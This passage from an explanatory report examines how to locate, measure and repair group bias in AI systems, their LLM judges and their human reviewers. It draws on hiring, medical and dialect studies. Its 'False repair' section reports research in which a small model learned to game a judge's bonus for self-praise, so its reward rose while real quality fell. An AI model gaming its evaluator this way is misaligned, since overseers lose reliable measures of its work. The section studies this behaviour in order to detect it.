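The repeated runs are necessary because a single run can't separate the judge's stable quirks from random variation. Anand nearly lost this information because the service that passed requests to the judges had stored their earlier answers and returned identical copies in 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. A team should check that each repeat produces a new judgment rather than a stored copy.

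A large judge effect doesn't necessarily distort a comparison. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that judges' constant offsets accounted for more than 94% of the variance in MT-Bench results in its usual set-up. Like severity, an offset that applies equally to every system and group cancels out when one score is subtracted from another.

A common set-up uses one judge and one prompt, so it contains no variation between evaluators. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows that a standard reliability coefficient can then reflect the choice of responses as much as the judge's errors. A team that can use only one judge can still reword its prompt several times and see how much the gap changes. Adding human evaluators gives a stronger test, since LLM judges may share a bias. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability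 Theory* (2025) makes this kind of comparison by treating "human or AI" as one of the crossed factors.

### An outcome outside the evaluation

To find a bias that all the evaluators share, the team needs a record that the evaluators didn't help make. The system's own decisions shouldn't affect that record either. For example, if a hospital gives extra care to the patients an algorithm flags, their later health reflects that care as well as the accuracy of the prediction.

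Zhang and Esposito used support tickets to check the reviewers' finding that the agent had improved. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about other technical problems, which supports the finding. Comparing the two kinds of ticket helps account for changes that affect the whole help desk, such as a rise in traffic. But only some people complain, and the mix of candidates changed during the study. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants to jobs posted in April and 44% of applicants to jobs posted in August. Zhang and Esposito therefore used the tickets to confirm only the direction of the change, not its size. Tickets would be even riskier for comparing groups, because a group that rarely complains would seem well served.

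Official statistics can serve the same purpose, but turning them into a benchmark requires assumptions. Khanna and colleagues showed GPT-5 the same pairs of faces they had shown people, and compared both sets of guesses with official earnings. They expected respondents to pick each face in proportion to the median earnings of that person's group. By that rule, respondents should pick an Asian man (median $1,759 a week) over a Black woman ($942) 65.1% of the time. But someone who knew only those medians and wanted to be right as often as possible would pick the Asian man every time.

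The researchers report that GPT-5 was much more biased than people. Part of that difference may come from the method, because they ran the model 100 times and kept its majority answer for each pair, which turns a 60% preference into a certain choice. GPT-5's reported score for Latino men, 1.042, is also higher than the published formula allows, since the formula subtracts one probability from another and can't exceed 1. The direction of the bias is more trustworthy than its size. Both GPT-5 and the human participants picked Latino men more often than official earnings would justify.

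### An invented example with three sets of scores

Suppose a chatbot answers 500 questions from each of two groups. Group A writes in standard English and group B in AAVE. One panel of experts sees the questions rewritten in standard English, which hides the dialect. A second panel, picked at random from the same pool, sees the original questions, and so does a judge. All three score the same answers.

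| Evaluator | Accepted, group A | Accepted, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who can't see dialect | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| Experts who can see dialect | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Judge | 76% | 64% | 12 points |

Hiding the dialect leaves a gap of 6 points, which is the provisional estimate of how much worse the chatbot serves group B. The estimate is provisional because group B may have asked harder questions, or the experts may dislike something about the style of the answers. The team can check the first possibility by sending the chatbot the same questions in both dialects.

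Seeing the dialect costs group B another 6 points and group A nothing. On the simplest reading, this is evaluator-induced bias.

The judge's acceptance rate is 4 points lower than the second panel's in both groups, which looks like severity. If the team had checked the judge only against that panel, whose experts could see the dialect, it would have subtracted the constant 4 points and concluded that the judge had no group bias. But compared with the other panel, the judge adds 6 points to the gap, just as the experts who saw the dialect did. The judge may do so for a different reason, such as reacting to shorter answers. If its gap falls to 6 points when it reads the rewritten questions, the dialect is responsible for the increase.

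The first panel's figure for group A and the judge's figure for group B therefore differ by 16 points, of which 6 come from the chatbot, 6 from the reaction to dialect and 4 from severity.

With 500 answers per group, the first panel's gap has a 95% margin of error of about 5.2 points. The extra 6 points are somewhat more certain because both panels scored the same answers. If the panels disagree on 8% of group A's answers and 14% of group B's, their margin of error is about 4.1 points.

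### Whether hiding the dialect removed relevant information

Another explanation for the experts' scores fits the table equally well. In AAVE, "my chest be hurting" means the pain comes back regularly. The chatbot might take it to mean that the pain has just started, and give advice for the wrong problem. An expert who sees the original question would reject the answer, but one who sees it rewritten as "my chest is hurting" would accept it, because the rewrite contains the same mistake. If so, the second panel is right, the chatbot's true gap is 12 points, and hiding the dialect concealed half of it.

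A third panel can separate these explanations. It judges the answers against questions that native speakers have rewritten in standard English with their full meaning kept, here "my chest hurts regularly". If this panel accepts 74% of group B's answers, the missing meaning made no difference, and the second panel was reacting to the dialect. If it accepts 68%, the second panel was correctly rejecting misunderstandings. At 70%, 4 of the 6 points would come from misunderstandings and 2 from the reaction to dialect. The team should also read the roughly 70 group B answers on which the original panels disagreed, preferably with a native speaker.

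Hiding identity has caused this kind of trouble in practice. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a French programme that randomly gave participating firms résumés with or without names. Firms that got anonymous résumés became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. The researchers explain that the firms had volunteered, so they weren't typical employers, and that without names they could no longer make allowances for weak points in a minority candidate's résumé.

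Blinding can also remove too little. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) deleted names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from résumés and interview transcripts, and the ratio between the groups' selection rates changed relatively little. The models may not have been relying on those signs, or they may have inferred race and gender from the job histories and dialect that remained.

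### Nine farming tools scored by experts and language models

The Multidimensional Digital Inclusiveness Index rates how well digital farming tools serve people such as women, young people and rural communities. A full evaluation takes six to eight months, so Pewinya and colleagues tested whether language models could produce similar scores faster. Grok, Gemini and GPT-4o each scored nine tools at three temperature settings, which control how much a model's answers vary. (The researchers also tested GPT-5, which had no such setting.)

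The correlation between the models' scores and the experts' averaged 0.89 for Grok, 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.79 for Gemini. Yet the model scored the tool lower than the experts did in 78 of the 81 comparisons, the same in two and higher in one. The average shortfall was 8.4 percentage points.

The 81 comparisons cover only nine tools, so they aren't 81 independent pieces of evidence. But the average shortfall was positive for every tool, and the overall average has a 95% margin of error of only about 3 points even when each tool counts as a single observation. The difference is real, but it is still unclear whether the system or the evaluator caused it.

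Correlation can't show whether a gap comes from the system or the evaluator, because it ignores constant differences. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) recommends reporting two versions of the intraclass correlation, one for consistency and one for absolute agreement. Averaging the models' scores for each tool gives an ordinary correlation of 0.90 with the experts and a consistency of 0.85, but an absolute agreement of only 0.51. Sachdeva and Boudol similarly found that language models and humans ranked comments for hate speech in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.916), but the models had a much higher threshold for the most serious categories, such as calls for violence.

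Pewinya and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to missing information rather than model bias. Developers had left between 8 and 29 questions unanswered per tool, and tools with more unanswered questions tended to have larger shortfalls. The correlation is about 0.62, but with nine tools its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.91. A linear fit predicts a shortfall of 2 points for a tool with no missing answers, plus or minus nearly 8 points. Missing data could therefore explain most of the shortfall or almost none of it.

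The explanation doesn't fit individual tools well. A drought monitor with 12 unanswered questions fell short by 8.6 points on average, and a water-productivity tool with 29 fell short by 8.4.

Missing answers also can't explain the differences between models, because all of them received the same information. Grok's average shortfall was 5.4 points, and GPT-4o's was 11.3. If Grok's scores were fair or too low, at least 5.9 points of GPT-4o's shortfall came from how it scored. If Grok's scores were too high, GPT-4o may be the more accurate model. Every prompt included instructions to act as a senior professional and evaluate the tools critically, which may have made all the models stricter.

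**Lenient experts.** The same scores would result if the models were right and the experts too generous. The study has only one human score per tool and no outside outcome, so we can't tell from it whether the experts were too generous or the models too harsh. The shortfall (the experts' score minus the model's) was larger for tools that the experts rated highly, with a correlation of about 0.78. This would happen if experts were generous to tools they liked or if models avoided high scores. But part of the correlation is automatic, because an expert score that is too high by chance also increases the shortfall.

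*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) has the same ambiguity. Native speakers of ten African languages mostly gave language lessons higher scores than GPT-5.2 did, and the size of the difference varied by language. The researchers suggest that the model may have scored the lessons too low, but lenient scoring by the speakers would produce the same pattern.

**Unequal information.** The human and AI scores may not measure quite the same thing. Pewinya and colleagues state that both sides analysed identical data, but they also describe the human benchmark as the full index and the AI scores as partial evaluations of domain-specific indicators. Nisansa, Barzan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learnings from the Multidimensional Digital Inclusiveness Index* that a full evaluation combines evidence from developers, experts, users and people affected by a tool's output. If the human scores included users' experience,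 and users liked the tools more than their documents would suggest, the AI scores could be lower than the human scores even if neither were biased.

Even if missing answers are the cause, the models may still be biased. Nisansa and colleagues note that gaps in the data often reflect poor internet access or divided responsibilities rather than faults in the tool. A model that scores blank answers low would then penalise tools from places with poor internet access, which is a flaw in a measure of digital inclusion. Developers of one well-documented tool had answered in a guided video interview, while those of the tool with 29 gaps had filled in an online form alone.

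One table also lists a "mean absolute error" of −2% for Grok at the highest temperature on one tool, but an absolute error can't be negative. The table's entries appear to be plain differences with most of their signs dropped. Counting this one as 2% raises Grok's average error at that setting from 3% to 4%, which is still the lowest in the table. The researchers also used the same nine tools to pick this setting as the best of nine combinations of model and temperature, so it will probably do less well on new tools.

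Several inexpensive tests could distinguish between the explanations. The team could delete answers at random from the best-documented tools and have the models score them again, which would show how missing data affects the scores of the same tool. It could rerun the scoring without the instruction to be critical. It could also have experts score only the indicators that the models scored, using only the text that the models received. If the experts still give higher scores, the team would need an outside record, such as how many women and older farmers manage to use each tool, to tell whether the experts are too lenient or the models too severe.

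### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely source | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator's scores for the same reply change with the user's name or dialect | The evaluator, if the cue is irrelevant | Ask people who know the dialect whether both versions mean the same |
| The cue has no effect, but the gap remains | The system, harder questions, or the evaluator's reaction to style | Score replies that people have written to be equally good for both groups |
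| One evaluator reports the same gap for every system | The evaluator, the test items, or a flaw the systems share | Add evaluators of another kind, such as humans alongside judges |
| Every evaluator reports a larger gap for one system than for the others | That system | Send it the same questions in each group's wording |
| The gap appears only when one judge scores one system | The judge's reaction to that system's style, or self-preference | Use a judge from another model family |
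| Two evaluators rank cases alike, but one always scores lower | Severity on one side or leniency on the other | Compare both with an outside record |
| The gap changes when reviewers join or leave | Differences between reviewers | Have old and new reviewers score the same items |
| The gap shrinks when evaluators can't see the group | Evaluator bias, or the loss of relevant information | Hide the cue but restore the meaning, then score again |
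| The gap grows with the number of missing answers | Unequal information, or how the evaluator treats blanks | Delete answers from complete cases and score them again |
| The evaluators agree with each other but not with an outside record | A bias they share, or a fault in the record | Find a second record with different weaknesses |

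## Repairing the system and checking that the repair worked

When a team has traced a gap to the system, it can change the target or inputs, the training data, the training objective, or the system's scores. Changes at later stages usually take less work, but they leave faults from earlier stages in place.

### Changing the target or the inputs

A new target can fix a fault in the reference standard. The maker of the medical-cost algorithm, for example, added health to its target and cut the excess illness among Black patients by 84%. Most other repairs can't fix such a fault because they still rely on the old labels. A new target somewhat reduces accuracy on the old one and often requires collecting new labels.

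Deleting the group variable is much easier, but the results are often disappointing. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, used 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital to train and test two models that predicted whether a patient would be admitted, one with the patient's race as an input and one without. Sensitivity here is the share of admitted patients that the model flagged.

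| Patients | Sensitivity with race | Sensitivity without race | Specificity without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Black | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Hispanic | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.90 |

Deleting the race variable didn't change overall accuracy, and it helped Black and Hispanic patients. But the model still missed many more of them than of White patients. Part of the remaining gap probably exists because the hospital admitted 43% of White patients but only 29% of Black and 25% of Hispanic patients, so fewer Black and Hispanic patients' scores passed a common cut-off.

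Proxies can also preserve part of a gap. Suppose past staff admitted 40% of group A and 30% of group B with the same symptoms, and the two groups are equally large. Four-fifths of group B live in one of two districts, and four-fifths of group A live in the other. A model that uses the district but not the group will predict an admission rate of 32% for the first district and 38% for the second. Its average prediction is 36.8% for group A and 33.2% for group B, so deleting the group label shrinks the gap from 10 percentage points to 3.6 but doesn't close it.

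Real proxies can be harder to spot than a district. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a college alumni group to anonymised résumés. Language models treated candidates from historically Black colleges differently from those from mostly White ones. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models trained only to detect disease on chest X-rays had also picked up patients' age, sex and race.

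Removing race from a model can hurt the group the removal is meant to protect. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. Removing race from that model would understate a typical Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* found that removing race from a lung-screening model made far fewer African Americans eligible for screening.

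The labels may explain the difference. When the target is a past human decision, such as admission, a group variable helps the model copy any bias in that decision, but the variable can stand in for unrecorded risks when the target is a health outcome. A team should therefore train the model with and without the variable and compare the errors in each group.

### Resampling and reweighting the data

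Resampling changes how often each kind of case appears in the training data. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026), a review of 16 repair studies, describes a model of heart attack and stroke risk that used the records of 109,490 people. Its developers duplicated only the records of women who had the illness. In one version of the model, the gap in sensitivity between men and women fell from 13.6 points to 2.7. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which reviews the same study, reports that deleting the protected attributes or simply evening out the size of the groups didn't significantly reduce the bias.

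Copying ill patients works because it makes the illness look more common in that group, but it also distorts the predicted risks. If every ill woman appears three times, the odds of illness among women in the data triple, and a model trained on these data will predict a 25% risk for a woman whose true risk is 10%. The scores then need recalibrating before a doctor can read them as probabilities. Tseng and colleagues also warn that if a group has only a handful of ill patients, the model may memorise them. Discarding cases from the larger group avoids that problem but wastes data.

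Reweighting keeps every case and changes how much it counts. A common formula gives each combination of group *a* and outcome *y* the weight

$$w(a,y) = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}$$

Suppose a firm hired 40% of applicants from group A and 20% from an equally large group B. Reweighting gives hired applicants from B a weight of 1.5 and those from A a weight of 0.75, so the model learns from data in which both groups have a hiring rate of 30%. This is sensible if the old difference was unfair. But if the outcome is a disease that really is twice as common in group A, the model would learn from the same weights that it is equally common in both. Chen and colleagues describe a model of pain after surgery in which reweighting reduced bias in some cases and introduced it in others.

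### Adding constraints and adversaries to training

Training normally minimises prediction error. A developer can add a penalty for the gap:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{gap}$$

A larger λ reduces the gap but increases the total number of errors. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the person's group from the main model's internal representation of the case, and training penalizes the main model whenever that prediction is correct. This targets proxies directly, but it can also remove useful information when group membership affects the risk, as sex does for breast cancer.

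Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on one collection of chest X-rays to compare such methods. Ordinary models missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Adversarial training, and a method that concentrates on the worst-served group, could close that gap with little loss of overall performance on the same hospital's data.

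In identifying X-rays without any disease, the models with smaller error gaps between groups tended to have larger differences in calibration. Fairness also often failed to carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, the models that were fairer at the original hospital were *less* fair elsewhere. Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information gave better results at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital.

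### Recalibrating scores and moving cut-offs

A team that can't retrain a model can still adjust its scores. Tseng and colleagues describe an algorithm that compares predicted with observed risk in each subgroup, shifts the predictions if the difference exceeds a set tolerance, and repeats until every subgroup is within that tolerance. Applied to a cardiovascular risk score in about a million patients, it reduced the ratio of observed to predicted odds from 1.25 to 1.04. The smallest subgroup had 5,000 people; in a subgroup of a few dozen, the algorithm would be correcting for chance differences.

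Separate cut-offs can equalise error rates, but they trade one kind of error for another. In the Boston admissions data, a lower cut-off for Black patients could raise the model's sensitivity for them to the level for White patients. The model would then flag about 800 more of the 7,113 Black patients in the test data who were admitted. If specificity also fell to the White patients' level, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 more Black patients who were not admitted. The team also has to know each patient's group when it uses the model, and to justify treating two people with the same score differently.

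### Why most published repairs report success

*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies, about 85% of which reported that their repair had worked. All 35 used existing data, and none tested a repair in live care. The review appeared in June 2026, but its search deliberately stopped at November 2022 to exclude the period after ChatGPT's release.

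The 85% is the share of research teams that judged their own repair a success. The teams had no common threshold for success, and none asked patients or clinicians how large a reduction would matter. Gadhoumi and colleagues suspect publication bias, since a failed repair is harder to publish. Trying several methods inflates the rate further. A repair that does nothing has about an even chance of producing a slightly smaller gap on a given test, so a team that tries three unrelated repairs that do nothing has about an 87.5% chance of seeing a smaller gap at least once.

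The count may also contain mistakes in the other direction. The review lists Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the medical-cost algorithm as one of two in which "no effect could be observed", although that study reported the 84% reduction.

Earlier evidence has similar weaknesses. Chen and colleagues' 2024 review covered 20 studies. Of the 15 that tried a repair, 12 reported better performance, but 8 of the 20 measured only general performance, which can improve while the gap between groups widens. None of the models was in clinical use. Tseng and colleagues graded the evidence more strictly in their review, which was published in September 2026 and searched the literature up to October 2024. They classed 11 of 16 studies as preliminary and 5 as clinically validated, and found none with enough evidence from real use. Several of the studies addressed rare outcomes, such as faulty radiotherapy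 plans, rather than groups of people.

These reviews are good evidence that developers can shrink a measured gap on stored data. They say very little about whether patients benefit.

### Repairing language models

Telling a language model not to discriminate is the easiest repair, but it is unreliable. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) tested this on university admissions with Gemma, which had an initial bias score of 13.54. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal and unethical raised the score by 70%. Stronger wording seemed to help only because the model rejected so many applicants that it was useless. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that neither of two anti-bias prompts consistently reduced bias in hiring.

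*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that telling models to ignore race and gender mostly reduced the gaps between groups, but moved the models' answers further from the ones they gave when they couldn't see race or gender. If the information is irrelevant and easy to remove, removing it is safer than asking the model to ignore it.

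Anti-bias instructions can also work in a simple test but fail in use. Karvonen and Marks found little bias when models given such instructions judged plain résumés. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

They instead edited the model's internal activity. They averaged its activations for texts about each group, took the difference between the averages as a "direction" for race or gender, and set every new input's activations to the midpoint along it. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in all their tests. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two model families and by 1% to 3.7% for a third. The method needs access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't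 have.

Other repairs have done worse. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) ran 160 repairs on ten small models, with each repair targeting stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession. On a score that reflected both stereotyping and coherence, the targeted category improved significantly in 20.6% of runs, while the other three categories got significantly worse in 31.5% of checks. On stereotyping alone, the best technique, which edits the model's weights, reduced the targeted bias in 72.5% of its runs. The other three techniques, including prompting, did so in 35% to 45% of theirs.

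Averages can hide this kind of harm. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three models on questions about gender, such as which of two teachers is better. Sometimes the right answer is that nobody can tell. After training, overall accuracy rose for every characteristic tested, including age and religion, but all three models did significantly worse on questions about physical appearance that didn't give enough information to answer. For conventional models, *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) found that harm to untargeted characteristics is milder when they are positively correlated with the targeted ones.

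The language models in these repair studies are mostly small or several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

### False repair

A repair can also improve the score without improving the system. Suppose a chatbot's replies are equally good for two groups, with a true quality of 4.0, but the judge takes 0.4 points off the short, plain replies that patients with limited literacy receive. The developers see a gap and tune the chatbot until the gap disappears. The chatbot now sends those patients long replies, which the judge scores at 4.0. Their true quality is only 3.7 because patients find them harder to follow, so the repair has created a real gap that the judge doesn't detect.

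Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, produced this effect on purpose. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to score well with a judge, and in some runs added a bonus for answers with a chosen feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight set-ups the model learned to exploit the bonus, so its reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training with the ordinary judge raised the score to 47.4, but training with the judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

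Another judge may fail to detect the damage. When the researchers repeated the self-praise training on instruction-following tasks, the model's score fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a test of that skill, but went from 10.3 to 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) also found that answers trained against one judge misled judges from other model families. A retest therefore needs a different kind of evaluator, such as human experts, a computer check or a later outcome.

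A system that passes a check halfway through training may fail by the end. Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478 of training, and started earlier when the rewarded feature tended to occur in good answers anyway.

### Rules for the retest

1. **Use fresh data.** The team shouldn't have used the test items to train the system or to choose between repairs, and some should come from another site if the system will run there. If error rates are about 15% and the team scores 500 new replies per group before the repair and another 500 after it, the change in the gap has a margin of error of about 6 points. A fall from 10 points to 5 could then be chance. Running both versions on the same fresh items usually narrows the margin.
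2. **Include a control.** The team should compare the repaired system with one that had the same extra training without the repair. One of Paraschou and colleagues' models, Mistral 7B, improved partly because it learned to answer in the required format.
3. **Change the evaluator.** People who don't know which version wrote each reply should score a random sample from both. If the judge reports an improvement and they don't, the team should treat the repair as unproven.
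4. **Measure the gap in several ways, and report each group's own results.** In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, the model that included race had the smallest spread between groups. But part of the reason was that it ranked Black patients' risks slightly less well than before (an AUC of 0.76 instead of 0.79), and they had been the best-served group.
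5. **Check the groups that the repair didn't target.** This includes overlapping groups, and separate results for clear and ambiguous cases. So many checks can easily produce a false alarm, so a worrying result calls for more data before the team abandons the repair.
6. **Set the pass mark beforehand.** A hospital might tolerate a gap of up to 5 points and a rise of up to 2 points in any group's error rate, and require the whole confidence interval for each to stay within its limit.

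## Where human experts help and where they pass bias on

Even a repaired system makes mistakes, so many organisations have an expert check its output before anyone acts on it. This protects people only if the expert notices the mistakes. An expert who accepts them passes on the system's bias, and one who corrects them more often for some groups than for others adds a new bias.

### The case for experts at every stage

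*Human-Centric AI to Mitigate AI Biases* (Harfouche, Quinio and Bugiotti, 2023) proposes a two-stage framework. First, people contribute their knowledge to the AI's design and training. Then people and the AI make decisions together, with the AI explaining its predictions in terms its users understand. This is meant to let the AI catch human errors and people catch the AI's biases.

The framework draws on two projects in "design science", research in which people build a tool for a practical problem and take general lessons from building it. One was SCHOPPER, a simulator that lets archaeologists test ideas about how Palaeolithic people behaved. It uses records from 51 years of digging at a cave in Tautavel, in southern France. An archaeologist could catch a rule of behaviour that fits the records only because bone and stone survive and wood rots. But the summary by the project's funder, the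 French research agency ANR, doesn't list reducing bias among the aims (*Simulating prehistoric humans behaviors in their palaeoevironnements for investigation*).

The other project, VRAIlexia, recommends study aids to university students with dyslexia. *Determining the Difficulties of Students With Dyslexia via Virtual Reality* (Yeguas-Bolívar, Alcalde-Llergo and colleagues, 2024) describes early models based on a survey of 719 students in Italy. The students rated their difficulties, and rated aids such as audio books and concept maps from 0 to 5. The models used the difficulty ratings to predict whether a student would find each aid useful, and were right about 90% of the time for tools and 93% for learning strategies.

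A dyslexia specialist could find at least two shortcomings here. The models predict which aids students like, but those may not be the aids that help them learn. The definition of "useful" also shifted, because the researchers tried several cut-offs on the rating scale. The best results came from cut-offs of 1 and 4, which they acknowledge left the classes unbalanced. If 90% of students rate an aid above 1, a program that recommends it to everyone is right 90% of the time without using any information about dyslexia.

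Experts had real faults to catch, but there is little evidence that catching them improved anyone's outcome. Neither the early VRAIlexia results nor ANR's summary includes a comparison of decisions made with and without experts. Hashky and Ragan (2026) survey people's role in removing bias from AI and point out that people can introduce bias as well as reduce it. *Beyond Isolation* (2025) argues that finding out which they do requires testing people and AI together, because testing each separately misses how one affects the other.

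### An experiment with biased hiring advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran such a test at the University of Washington and Indiana University. They asked 528 people recruited online to screen résumés for 16 jobs, half with high pay and status and half with low. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to pick three of five male candidates. Two candidates were White, two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The other four were about equally qualified, judging by ratings other people had given their work histories beforehand. Names and student societies signalled race.

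Participants had to pick three people, so one racial group normally got two places and the other got one. The table shows how often White candidates got two places, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| AI's advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral (one candidate from each group) | 49% | 54% |
| Both White candidates, no others | 90% | 85% |
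| Both non-White candidates, no others | 9% | 14% |

Without AI, or with neutral AI, people chose the groups at roughly equal rates. When the AI's advice was severely biased, they chose the group it favoured about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and 85% for low-status ones. Reversing the advice changed how often they chose a given group by 81 percentage points for high-status jobs and 71 for low-status ones.

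The rules forced participants to pick at least one non-White candidate, so the 90% doesn't mean that they rejected nearly all of them. In the high-status scenarios where the AI recommended only White candidates, each White candidate was selected about 95% of the time and each non-White candidate about 55%. The ratio of the non-White rate to the White rate is 0.58, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Always following the AI's advice would have produced a ratio of 0.5, so participants undid very little of the bias.

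The researchers also tested milder bias, copied from three real language models that ranked the same kind of résumés. Those models favoured White candidates 61% to 84% of the time, depending on the job and the comparison group. Participants again favoured White candidates at close to the AI's rate, with no statistically significant difference.

Having a low opinion of the AI only partly protected people from its bias. Among those who said its recommendations weren't important to them, severe advice changed decisions by an average of only 4 points when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people guard against the biases they have heard of and miss the others.

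Some participants took an implicit-association test before screening and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures when, for example, "White" and "high status" share a key. Taking it first raised the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates in high-status jobs by about 13%, and lowered the preference for Asian candidates in low-status jobs by about as much. The overall interaction between test order and job status was significant (*p* = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was. Participants' test scores didn't predict their decisions. If the effect is real, it probably comes from the reminder about stereotypes. A team shouldn't rely on it to stop reviewers from following an AI.

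### Recruiters who corrected an AI's list

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found much more encouraging results at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 people per vacancy. Since 2023, an algorithm has shown them 100 recommended candidates before they start searching, and they can use the list or skip it.

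The study covers 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. It measures the ratio of women's selection rate to men's, where 1 is parity. To calculate this ratio for the AI alone, the researchers selected as many candidates from the top of its list as the recruiter contacted.

| Who chose the candidates | Jobs | Ratio of women's to men's selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 58,765 | 0.699 |
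| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 37,070 | 0.854 |

The combination came closest to parity. For recruiters who used the list, the ratio was 0.791 among the people they contacted from it and 0.876 among those they found afterwards. The ratio also rose with the attention recruiters gave a candidate, from 0.734 for CVs they saw in their results to 0.783 for those they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted.

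These figures support two claims, and the much better supported one is that recruiters corrected the AI. On the jobs where they used its list, automatically contacting the top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.710, while the recruiters' final selection reached 0.854. Both figures cover the same jobs, so the type of job can't explain the improvement.

The claim that the AI made the recruiters fairer is weaker, because recruiters decided for each job whether to use the list, partly by how hard the job seemed and which industry it was in. The algorithm produced a list for every job, so we can compare the lists recruiters used with the ones they skipped. The AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 on the jobs where recruiters used the list, and the overall ratio of 0.699 implies roughly 0.68 on the jobs where they didn't. Recruiters had no influence on what the lists contained, so this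 difference of 0.03 must come from differences between the jobs. For the full lists of 100, the same calculation gives a difference of nearly 0.05.

The combination's advantage over recruiters alone was 0.041, so differences between the jobs could account for most or all of it. The paper's text gives the advantage as 0.063, but that is the gap between 0.876 and 0.813, which leaves out the people contacted from the AI's list. The order of work may also partly explain the 0.876. If a recruiter has already contacted several strong male candidates from the list, a larger share of the strong candidates left to find will be women.

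An average near parity can also hide large differences. In about 85% of the 87 job categories, women were less likely than men to hear from a recruiter. The ratio was 0.37 in telecommunications and 2.43 for medical secretaries.

### Why the two results differ

The Jobindex recruiters and the experiment's participants worked under different conditions. The recruiters were professionals who could open any CV and search for as long as their workload allowed. The participants earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and the researchers discarded the 15% of scenarios in which they picked the unqualified candidate. Professional experience may not explain why the results differed, though, because participants with more hiring experience followed the AI about as much as the others did.

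Jobindex also hides names, photographs, birth dates and gender from recruiters, so they couldn't favour men just by looking at these details, although a CV can still hint at a candidate's gender. The algorithm may have learned its preference from decisions recruiters made when they could see names and photographs. If so, recruiters who could no longer see them were correcting a bias that came from their own profession.

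The biggest difference may be what the advice was for. In the experiment, the AI recommended two of four about equally good candidates, while a recruiter at Jobindex who disliked the AI's candidates had thousands of alternatives. Someone with no preference among the four loses nothing by using the recommendation as a tie-break, and can't see the bias from one scenario. The result shows how bias gets through when the reviewer is indifferent, which must be common in real shortlisting, but it doesn't show that people would follow the AI when another candidate was clearly better.

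The AI's bias also differed between the two cases. In their severe condition, Wilson and colleagues simulated an AI that recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other, to find the limits of people's behaviour. Jobindex's bias was real and milder, and it concerned gender, while the experiment concerned race among men.

Neither study can show whether the decisions were good. The candidates in the experiment were invented, and Jobindex doesn't know whom employers hired. It does know how candidates replied, and jobs with a more balanced selection didn't get fewer positive replies. The studies also didn't compare reviewers who judged candidates before seeing the AI's answer with reviewers who saw the answer first.

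### Automation bias in medicine and elsewhere

The participants in the experiment showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. This resembles the anchoring that occurs when labellers see a suggested answer. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because a machine gave it.

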